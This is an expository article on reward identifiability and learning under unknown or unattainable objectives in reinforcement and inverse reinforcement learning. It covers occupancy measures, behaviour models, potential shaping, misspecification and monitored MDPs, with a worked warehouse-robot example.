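# Learning under uncertain or unattainable objectives in reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

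## The true objective and two ways a learner can lack it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer chooses it so that a high total means the job was done well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from the behaviour of a person or another agent, called the demonstrator. Both fields assume a *true reward*, the reward function that expresses what the designer or demonstrator wants. A learner may be unable to use it, either because the evidence does not identify it or because the learner cannot achieve the best behaviour under it.

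### Return, occupancy and regret

Both fields describe a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the process starts, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average discounted total of the rewards it collects:

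J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, which keeps the infinite sum finite.

Suppose a warehouse robot can drive carefully, for a reward of 2 per step, or fast, for a reward of 3. Careful driving never topples it, but each fast step has a 1/9 chance of doing so, and a toppled robot stays down and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, always driving carefully returns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. If the robot always drives fast, its chance of still being upright is multiplied by 8/9 at each step, so the expected discounted reward t steps ahead is 3 × (0.9 × 8/9)ᵗ = 3 × 0.8ᵗ, and the return is 15. *Regret* is the return of the best available policy minus the return of the policy in use, under the same reward, so always driving fast has a regret of 20 − 15 = 5.

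The same numbers come out of a second calculation, on which much of the theory rests. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Always driving carefully gives "upright, careful" an occupancy of 10 and everything else 0. Always driving fast gives "upright, fast" and "toppled" an occupancy of 5 each. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the products gives the same returns as before, 10 × 2 = 20 for careful driving and 5 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 15 for fast driving.

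This holds in general, and the proof is short. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability of the pair times its reward. The return adds these up over t with weights γᵗ. Because the discounted sum converges, one may add over time first and over pairs second, and the sum over time is then exactly η(s, a). So

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a) = η · R,

the inner product of occupancy and reward. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof with a factor of 1 − γ in front, which turns the occupancy into a probability distribution and changes nothing of substance. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the formula splits evaluation into two steps: the first, from policy to occupancy, does not involve the reward at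 all, and the second is linear in it.

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the occupancies of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are occupancies of policies that never randomise. For the robot, it is the line segment between "always careful" and "always fast". A reward is a direction in this space, and finding the best policy means going as far as possible in that direction within the polytope, which is a linear programme. Its constraints require the discounted visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits, to that state or any other, that lead into it at the next step. For the careful robot, which always stays upright, this gives 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. Dividing each entry of the optimal occupancy by the total for its state then gives a policy.

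If two policies have the same occupancy, they have the same return under every reward, so a designer can know that they are equally good without knowing the true reward.

### The reverse problem

Sometimes the reward is easy to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is far from clear what to reward. People can still demonstrate such tasks. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first formally stated the resulting problem of finding the reward that the behaviour optimises, given the behaviour and the environment.

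Copying the demonstrator's actions is simpler than recovering the reward and may be enough in a familiar environment, but the reward can guide behaviour in situations that nobody demonstrated. Economists have long inferred preferences for this reason, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In one of Rawat and Rust's examples, Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for so long that past data hold little information about what a lower tax would do. A model of what car buyers want can still give a prediction. In machine learning, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

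Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions relate to their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) formally defines it as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Most work uses one of three behaviour models.

The *optimal* model assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected return and makes no mistakes.

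The *soft-optimal* model, also known as maximum causal entropy, assumes that the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is α times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In state s, the policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), where Q_soft is the value of the action, including all later bonuses. Skalse and Abate defend this model as a rough description of limited rationality. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing one connection can cause a long delay.

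The *Boltzmann* model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the ordinary return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β makes mistakes less likely. The formula resembles that of the soft-optimal model, but a Boltzmann demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, whereas a soft-optimal demonstrator accounts for its own later randomness.

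The choice of model changes both the predicted behavior and the inferred value of a fast step. Throughout the table, careful driving is worth 2 and lying toppled is worth 0. The middle column shows how often an upright robot would drive carefully if a fast step were worth 3. The last column gives the value of a fast step that an observer would infer after seeing careful driving on 73 percent of upright steps.

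| Behaviour model | Careful steps if a fast step is worth 3 | Inferred worth of a fast step if 73% are careful |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 4 |
| Soft-optimal, α = 1 | 78% | 3.3 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73% | 3 |

Under the optimal model, a demonstrator mixes two actions only when they have equal value, which here requires a fast step to be worth 4. The soft-optimal robot drives more carefully than the Boltzmann one because a toppled robot has no more choices to make, so it loses future bonuses as well as future rewards.

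### Objectives that the evidence does not identify

Suppose a neighbour takes the train to work every day. The train may be cheaper, or the neighbour may dislike driving or want the hour for reading. Watching the same commute for another year will not show which reason is right. The reasons lead to different choices when something changes, for instance when the employer starts to offer free parking.

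In the robot example, an observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal and sees only careful driving can conclude that 10 times the reward for a careful step is at least 5 times the reward for a fast step plus 5 times the reward for lying toppled. If the careful and toppled rewards are fixed at 2 and 0, the reward for a fast step can be anything up to 4. The set of all rewards that fit the evidence under a given behaviour model is the *feasible set*. The next section describes its structure. If the feasible set contains more than one reward no matter how much data the observer collects, the reward is only *partially identifiable*.

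This does no harm while the robot stays on the same floor, because careful driving is optimal under every candidate reward. Suppose the warehouse then lays rubber mats that prevent falls. If a fast step is worth 3, fast driving returns 30 and careful driving returns 20, so the robot should speed up. If a fast step is worth 1, it should keep driving carefully. The demonstrations fit both rewards perfectly, so the robot can't learn from them which to do.

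### Objectives that the learner cannot attain

In other cases the designer knows exactly what to reward, but achieving it is difficult. A baker may know exactly how a wedding cake should taste but have time for only a few trial cakes. If the final cake burns, the damage cannot be undone, and the best recipe may call for a temperature that the kitchen's oven cannot hold.

The robot can face all three obstacles: finite data, irreversible mistakes and a limited policy class. Suppose the designer knows the rewards 2, 3 and 0 but not the chance of a fall. Fast driving is the better policy only if that chance is below 1/18 per step. Ten fast steps without a fall are weak evidence that it is, because they occur about 31 percent of the time even when the chance is 1/9 and fast driving is a mistake. Each fast step also risks a fall. A robot that topples on its first fast step ends with a total of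 3, where careful driving would have brought 20. The toppled state is a *trap*, a state with low reward from which the learner can never recover. A robot that never tests its speed avoids the trap, but it gives up a return of 10 if the floor is one where falls cannot happen. The policy class is limited if the controller has a single speed setting for the whole building. Such a controller cannot match a policy that slows down only on the wet patches, however much data it has.

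Computation can also be an obstacle, even when the designer knows everything about the environment. A grid with N points for each of d continuous state variables has Nᵈ states. Rawat and Rust cite a lower bound showing that, for any algorithm, the worst-case work of approximating the best achievable return grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Special structure and approximation with neural networks can ease this difficulty. Chess programs trained by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players, but this does not mean that they play optimally.

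The two conditions are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. More footage of the same behaviour does not help to identify an unidentified reward, but another kind of evidence, such as behaviour on a different floor, may identify it. When the optimum is unattainable, more experience of the same environment may be what the learner needs, or it may destroy the learner. A learner can also face both conditions at once, with an unknown reward on an unfamiliar floor.

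### Replacing the objective

Suppose the designer wants to minimise regret in a new environment. Regret depends on the true reward, so if the reward is unknown, the designer does not know what quantity to minimise. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude that learning from evidence that leaves the reward unknown is not, as it stands, an optimisation problem. Besides planning, their framework covers tasks such as imitating a given policy and estimating how much better one policy is than another, and the loss for each depends on the true reward.

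The designer therefore has to replace the loss with something computable. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), by the same two researchers, replaces the unknown reward with what the designer does know, that it lies in the feasible set. The designer can then pick a single candidate, guard against the worst one, or average over them. A later section discusses this choice. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) had a more modest aim, to perform about as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward. Their algorithm achieves this even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because return is the inner product of occupancy and reward, so a policy whose occupancy matches the expert's has the same return as the expert whatever the reward is.

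When the designer knows the reward but the optimum is unattainable, the loss is easy to write down, but zero loss is the wrong standard of success. The learner needs a different standard, such as improving on current practice without risking a trap.

Every replacement can fail, and the failure may not show up in the figures the designer watches. Suppose the designer trains the robot on its new mats with a *proxy reward*, which only approximates the true reward, and that a fast step is worth 1 under this proxy. The robot drives carefully and scores 20, the highest possible score under the proxy. If a fast step is truly worth 3, the regret is 10.

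Anyone who trains or judges such a learner therefore has to ask four questions in order. The first is what the evidence shows about the true reward, because until that is clear, nobody can say which optimum the learner should reach. The second is whether the learner can reach that optimum with the data, margin for error and policies it has. If the true reward remains uncertain or the optimum is out of reach, the third question is what the learner should pursue instead. The fourth is what observation made outside training would show that this replacement has failed, since a learner can score perfectly on it and still have large true regret.

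## Finding which rewards fit the demonstrations

Training a learner on demonstrations first requires knowing which rewards could explain them. Suppose for now that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. Any remaining ambiguity about the reward then comes from the problem itself rather than from limited data.

### Constraints from an optimal demonstrator

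An optimal demonstrator's return is at least as high as that of any other policy. Because return is the inner product of occupancy and reward, a reward R belongs to the feasible set exactly when

η_E · R ≥ η · R for the occupancy η of every policy,

where η_E is the demonstrator's occupancy. Each of these conditions is linear in R, but there are a great many of them. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion policies that never randomise.

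A much shorter list is enough, because a policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it helps. In every state, the demonstrator's action must be worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then following the demonstrator's policy again. This leaves one inequality per state and alternative action, or 60 in the example. Ng and Russell proved this for rewards that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as

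(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π is the same table under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the expected return from each state under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying the result by P_π − P_a gives the difference in expected return from the next state between taking the demonstrator's action and taking a.

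For the warehouse robot, let c, f and z be the rewards for a careful step, a fast step and a step spent toppled. Careful driving returns 10c and lying toppled returns 10z. One fast step followed by careful driving returns f + 0.9 × (8/9 × 10c + 1/9 × 10z) = f + 8c + z. If careful driving is optimal, then 10c ≥ f + 8c + z, or

f + z ≤ 2c.

This inequality describes the whole feasible set. Setting c = 2 and z = 0 gives the earlier result that a fast step is worth at most 4.

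The reward c = f = z also satisfies the inequality, whatever the common value is. In any environment, a reward of k per step gives every policy the return k/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Amin and Singh note that no series of experiments can exclude this explanation, since an agent indifferent to all outcomes may behave like any other agent. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number, as in converting dollars to cents, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities *representational*. They call an ambiguity *experimental* if two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has seen.

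A program that searches for any feasible reward may therefore return a constant one, which is useless for training. Ng and Russell avoided this by choosing the reward under which the observed actions outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. Their rule yields a usable reward, but the demonstrations contain no evidence that the margins are wide under the demonstrator's actual reward.

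### Potential shaping

A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, because the frequencies of its actions show how much better one action is than another. The inequalities become equations, but these still do not determine the reward. For given transition probabilities, discount factor and entropy weight α, two rewards R and R′ produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some function Φ of the state satisfies

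R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for every s and a,

where s′ is the next state. Φ is called a *potential*, and the change from R to R′ is *potential shaping*. It gives the agent a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and charges it for leaving. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the theorem to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for Markov decision processes with an entropy bonus.

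The proof uses the soft value V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), which is the best achievable return from s, including bonuses for randomness. First suppose that R′ is a shaped version of R. Subtracting Φ(s) from every action value in s lowers V(s) by Φ(s) as well. Under R′, the new action values should therefore satisfy

R′(s, a) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q_soft(s, a) − Φ(s),

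and they do. All actions in a state have lost the same amount, so their probabilities stay the same.

For the other direction, take the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy:

α log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

If R and R′ both produce π, this equation holds for each of them. Subtracting one version from the other cancels the left-hand sides and leaves the shaping formula with Φ = V − V′. Cao and colleagues also show why the result is plausible by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns undetermined, one for each state's potential.

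If the robot drives carefully on 73 percent of upright steps and α = 1, the observer learns that f + z = 2c − 0.69, which confines the three rewards to a plane. An optimal demonstrator would have confined them only to one side of a plane. If c = 2 and z = 0, as before, the value of a fast step is about 3.3.

The observer can compare policies without identifying the reward, because shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)]. The bonuses and charges cancel along any path except for the charge at the start. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this fact and takes log π(a|s) as the reward, which is one of the shaped versions when α = 1. For the robot, that makes a careful step worth −0.31, a fast step −1.31 and a toppled step 0. Always driving carefully returns −3.1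 and always driving fast returns −6.6, a difference of 3.4. Rewards of 2, 3.3 and 0 for the same steps give the same difference.

### Why the remaining ambiguity matters in a new environment

This comparison is valid only if the transitions stay the same. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the starting state s0 has two actions. Action a gives reward 1 and leads to state X, and action b gives reward 0 and leads to state Y. X and Y are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them, and both give reward 0 at every step. Action a therefore has value 1 and action b has value 0.

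We can shape this reward by setting Φ(Y) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. Action a still gives a reward of 1, but b now gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and every step in Y gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Staying in Y forever has a value of −10, so b has a value of 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, as before. No one can tell the shaped reward from the original using demonstrations from this environment.

Suppose the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

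| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Original destinations, true reward | 1 | 0 |
| Original destinations, shaped reward | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped destinations, true reward | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped destinations, shaped reward | −8 | 9 |

A learner trained on the shaped reward now prefers b and has a true regret of 1. The 9 given for b was meant to offset the losses in Y, but now a leads to Y instead of b, and the shaped reward gives a nothing to offset those losses.

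This does not contradict a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which Cao and colleagues recall, that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. In that result, the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches, so it would change if actions led to different states. A reward recorded only by state and action contains the average bonus under the old transitions, so it would not change.

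### Evidence from several environments

To rule out the shaped reward, an observer can watch the same demonstrator in both versions. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal with α = 1. The log-odds of a, meaning the logarithm of the probability of a divided by that of b, are

- R(a) − R(b) + 0.9 × (V(X) − V(Y)) with the original destinations, and
- R(a) − R(b) − 0.9 × (V(X) − V(Y)) with the swapped ones.

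Under the true reward, both log-odds equal 1, and the demonstrator chooses a 73 percent of the time in each version. Averaging the two equations gives R(a) − R(b) = 1, and subtracting them gives V(X) = V(Y). Under the shaped reward, the log-odds after the swap would be −17, and the demonstrator would almost never choose a. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor would also have distinguished the true reward from the shaped one, because a preference for X over Y counts nine times as much as an immediate reward when γ = 0.9 and the same amount when γ = 0.5.

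Cao and colleagues prove the general version. When the environments or discount factors of two soft-optimal agents differ enough, either the observer can recover their shared reward up to a constant, or no single reward fits both agents. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the exact condition for *differ enough* in terms of shaping. Identification fails if two potentials, one for each environment, shape the reward into the same function, apart from trivial constant potentials.

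Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, the observer places the matrices I − γP_a of the two environments side by side, then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent rows, is one less than twice the number of states. For s0, X and Y the required rank is 5 but the actual rank is 4, so the observer can't tell how large the rewards in s0 are compared with those in X and Y. Adding 100 to the reward for both actions in s0 doesn't change the experts' behavior, because every run passes through s0 exactly once.

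Some rewards stay ambiguous however many experts the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that depends only on its own past. For example, a sailor's choices cannot reveal a love of sunshine if none of them affects the sun. Predicting behaviour in a new environment is easier than identifying the reward. An observer can do this if watching an expert there would add no information about the reward, and Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this. In a grid with changing winds, demonstrations from four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, were enough to train an optimal policy for other patterns, although the reward remained unidentified.

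Amin and Singh asked how few environments an experimenter needs if the experimenter can design them freely and the agent is optimal. Their procedure first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. It then offers a choice between staying in another state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also ran a test in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze where the largest reward was 10. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one state.

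All these results assume accurate transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can change the rank of a matrix, so an environment pair may pass the test by accident. To guard against this, they also give a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass.

### Assumptions about the reward

An observer who can't arrange a second environment can restrict the reward instead. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. Observing two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, but identifying the reward required a rank of 799. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, observing the same two experts was enough to identify it exactly.

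Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor*. In John Rust's well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing an engine, and the modeller enters the cost of doing so. Kang describes fixing the anchor's reward as a normalisation, because the model can still reproduce any soft-optimal behaviour in the observed environment. In other environments, it is a substantive assumption. In the example with s0, setting the rewards of b, X and Y to 0 recovers the original reward. If the demonstrator's true reward were the shaped one, the same anchor would fit the demonstrations just as well but predict the wrong action after the swap.

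A deadline can also help the observer. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a finite period can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states. Less time remains as the deadline approaches, so the agent's behaviour reveals how it weighs immediate reward against later reward.

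### Several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators who make mistakes can also narrow the feasible set if the observer knows roughly how bad the mistakes are. Suppose the careful and toppled rewards are again 2 and 0, and let f be the reward for a fast step. An optimal demonstrator who always drives carefully shows that f is at most 4. A second demonstrator always drives fast, and a supervisor knows that the resulting return is at most 5 below that of the best policy. The best policy's return is 20 and the fast driver's is 5f, so 5f must be at least 15, and f must be at least 3. So f is between 3 and 4. A fast step is therefore worth more than a careful one, and the robot should speed up once the rubber mats make falls impossible.

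Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, developed this idea into a general method. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a maximum regret ε_k. A reward is feasible if there is a function v of the state such that

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every s and a, and

E[v(s₀)] − η_k · R ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The first line makes v an upper bound on the return of any policy. The second keeps each demonstrator's return within its declared distance of that bound. All the conditions are linear, and adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards that satisfy them. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward would put at least one of them beyond its declared distance.

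A constant reward always fits the demonstrations, since it makes every policy optimal. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the fitting reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be poor. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The ideal route should have regret close to 0 under the learned reward. Its regret fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, which assumes the demonstrators are noisily optimal, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them left most of the shortcuts unused.

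The second test used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the learned score ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy therefore did worse than a constant reward, which carries no information and would score 50 percent.

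The results depend on the declared limits. If the supervisor had said that the penalty for fast driving was at most 2, the robot's observer would have concluded that a fast step is worth at least 3.6, which excludes a true value of 3. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the real ones are unknown, then tightening them while checking performance on separate data. If several rewards remain, a designer can guard against the worst of them, as in Lazzati and Metelli's Rob-ReL method, or average them into a reward centroid, but neither step reduces the ambiguity.

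### When the behaviour model is wrong

So far the feasible set has always contained the true reward, because the demonstrators behaved as the observer assumed. If they behave differently, the true reward may lie outside the set.

Suppose again that the robot's demonstrator drives carefully 73 percent of the time, with rewards of 2 for a careful step and 0 for lying toppled. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers that a fast step is worth 3.3. If the demonstrator is actually impatient, with γ = 0.5, the correct figure is about 1.3. An impatient driver cares little about the rewards it would lose after a fall, so if it still drives carefully, it must not value speed much. On the rubber mats, a robot would drive fast if it used the first figure and carefully if it used the correct one. Observing a million more steps would make the 73 percent estimate more precise but would not correct this mistake.

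*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate holds even if the model is wrong, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting reward, which may be far from the true one.

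Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give exact conditions on how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong by more than a chosen amount. They also study small changes in the observed policy and errors in the model's parameters. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate argue that some error in the behaviour model is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, since a complete model of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. For example, people often discount the future hyperbolically and dislike risk, while most models assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk. The same article cites a 2021 empirical study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behaviour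 models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

### Can an observer learn the behaviour model as well?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a demonstrator's reward and irrationality can't both be inferred from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They call the behaviour model a *planner*, and look for pairs of a planner and a reward that produce the observed policy. Any reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and output the observed policy regardless. The robot that always drives carefully might be a competent driver that dislikes falling, or it might love falling and always do the worst thing by its own standards.

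Armstrong and Mindermann show that a formal preference for simplicity does not rule out the second account, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates an object. Their argument has four steps.

1. Any program for a fitting pair becomes a program for the policy with one short addition, which applies the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
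2. A few absurd pairs need little more than the policy. One combines a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that always outputs the policy. Another pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward. These are therefore among the simplest explanations.
3. A sensible account of a person probably needs a longer program. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
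4. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise where it used to maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A sensible reward and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if any reward is possible, every policy could have at least half the maximum possible regret.

One reply is that a programming language could be designed to give the sensible pair the shortest program of all. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which operations such as changing a sign are short, though they note that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. The third step is also open to dispute. They call it a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. But even if it were false, the fourth step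 would still leave the observer unable to tell a reward from its opposite.

Another reply is that people do infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*. An AI system could use such assumptions too, and quite weak ones may be enough. The maximum regrets declared in Kim and colleagues' method are an example. With true rewards of 2, 3 and 0, reversing the signs would make careful driving the worst policy, with a regret of 5. A supervisor who knows that the driver's regret is below 5 can rule out the reversed reward, but has to know this from something other than the driving.

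A third approach is to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. The impossibility argument rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it does not rule out doing so when the observer also knows something about how competent the demonstrator is.

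### Checks that reveal a wrong model

A good fit in one environment is no evidence for the soft-optimal model. Cao and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even one that picks actions at random, is soft-optimal for some reward.

With several environments, the model may not fit all the demonstrations under any reward. In a third version of the example, where both a and b lead to X, the log-odds of choosing a should be the average of those in the first two versions, whatever the reward is. So a demonstrator who chose a 73 percent of the time in both should do so again. If this demonstrator chooses a only half the time, no reward fits all three versions. Either the behaviour model is wrong, the observer has misjudged the transitions, or the demonstrator's reward has changed.

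Rolland and colleagues' second rank condition shows where such a test is informative. If every reward that fits the earlier environments predicts the same behaviour in the new one, a failed prediction can't be due to an unidentified reward. The test must also be able to detect the suspected mistake. In the example, the discount factor γ cancels out of the average, so an observer with the wrong γ would pass. To detect that mistake, the observer could delay arrival at both X and Y by one step. If the demonstrator prefers one of them, the delay should multiply the influence of that preference by γ.

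Repeating the inference under other plausible models is also worthwhile. If the robot drives carefully 73 percent of the time and γ = 0.9, the optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann models all give a fast step a value of 3 or more, which implies that speeding up on the mats is better. With γ = 0.5, the optimal model gives a value of about 2.2, which still favors speeding up, but the soft-optimal and Boltzmann models give about 1.3 and 1.2, which favor careful driving. A designer should therefore measure the demonstrator's patience, γ, before laying the mats.

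Kim and colleagues' method can't give the clear warning of an empty feasible set, because the constant reward always fits. Limits that are too strict may instead leave rewards that are little use for learning what the demonstrators want. A more direct test is to pay the demonstrator a known reward, such as a fixed sum for each parcel delivered, and see whether the method recovers it.

A planner that minimises the negative of a reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the reward, so an observer cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone in any environment. The observer needs other information, such as people's judgements of how good an outcome is, although these judgements can also mislead a learner if the evaluators see only part of the situation.

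## Learning when some rewards are hidden or corrupted

A designer who can score the learner's behaviour does not have to infer the reward from a demonstrator. Suppose a supervisor gives the warehouse robot 2 points for each careful step, 3 for each fast one and 0 while it lies toppled. The robot can learn from these scores by trial and error as long as it receives them all, they are correct and they reflect everything that happened. If any of these conditions fails, several rewards may fit the feedback, just as several may fit demonstrations.

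### Rewards that the learner does not see

If the supervisor goes home at six, the robot's evening steps are worth as much as before, but it receives no scores for them. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this by adding a second process, the *monitor*, to the usual environment. The monitor has its own states (whether the supervisor is present), its own actions (asking for a score) and its own rewards (the cost of asking). At each step the agent acts on both processes. The environment generates a reward r_E, and the monitor passes on either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the agent sees no reward. The agent should maximise

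E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r_E + r_M) ],

where r_M is the monitor's reward. The sum includes every r_E, seen or unseen, and the monitor has no influence on r_E. A household robot that spills water while the owner is out has done as badly as one that spills it in front of the owner.

Two tasks are *indistinguishable* if every policy leads to the same observations with the same probabilities in both. Parisi and colleagues call a task *solvable* if a single policy is optimal in all the tasks indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable task is *hopeless* if the observations do not rule out any reward function for the environment. For example, suppose rubber mats prevent the warehouse robot from falling, γ = 0.9, and every reward lies between 0 and 3.

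- If the supervisor scores every kind of step on weekdays and nothing at weekends, the task is solvable, because the weekday scores also apply at weekends.
- If the supervisor never scores fast steps, the task is unsolvable. Careful driving returns 20, and fast driving could return anything from 0 to 30. The robot can still learn that careful driving is better than standing still for a reward of 0.
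- If the supervisor never scores anything, the task is hopeless.

An unseen reward matters only if it could change which policy is best. Without the mats, a robot that drives fast soon falls, so fast driving returns at most 15. Careful driving is then optimal whatever the reward for a fast step, so the robot can solve the task without ever observing that reward.

### Why an unseen reward is not zero

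Most reinforcement learning software needs a number at every step, so a programmer may enter 0 when no reward arrives. Parisi and colleagues show how this can make an agent prefer the worse of two trips. In their example, three places, A, B and C, lie in a row. A round trip between A and B brings rewards of −10 and 2, and a round trip between B and C brings −1 and 1. The agent can ask for monitoring, which reveals the reward, without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as 0, it can ask only when the reward will be positive. The trip between A and B then appears to be worth 2 and the other trip 1, although their true totals are −8 and 0.

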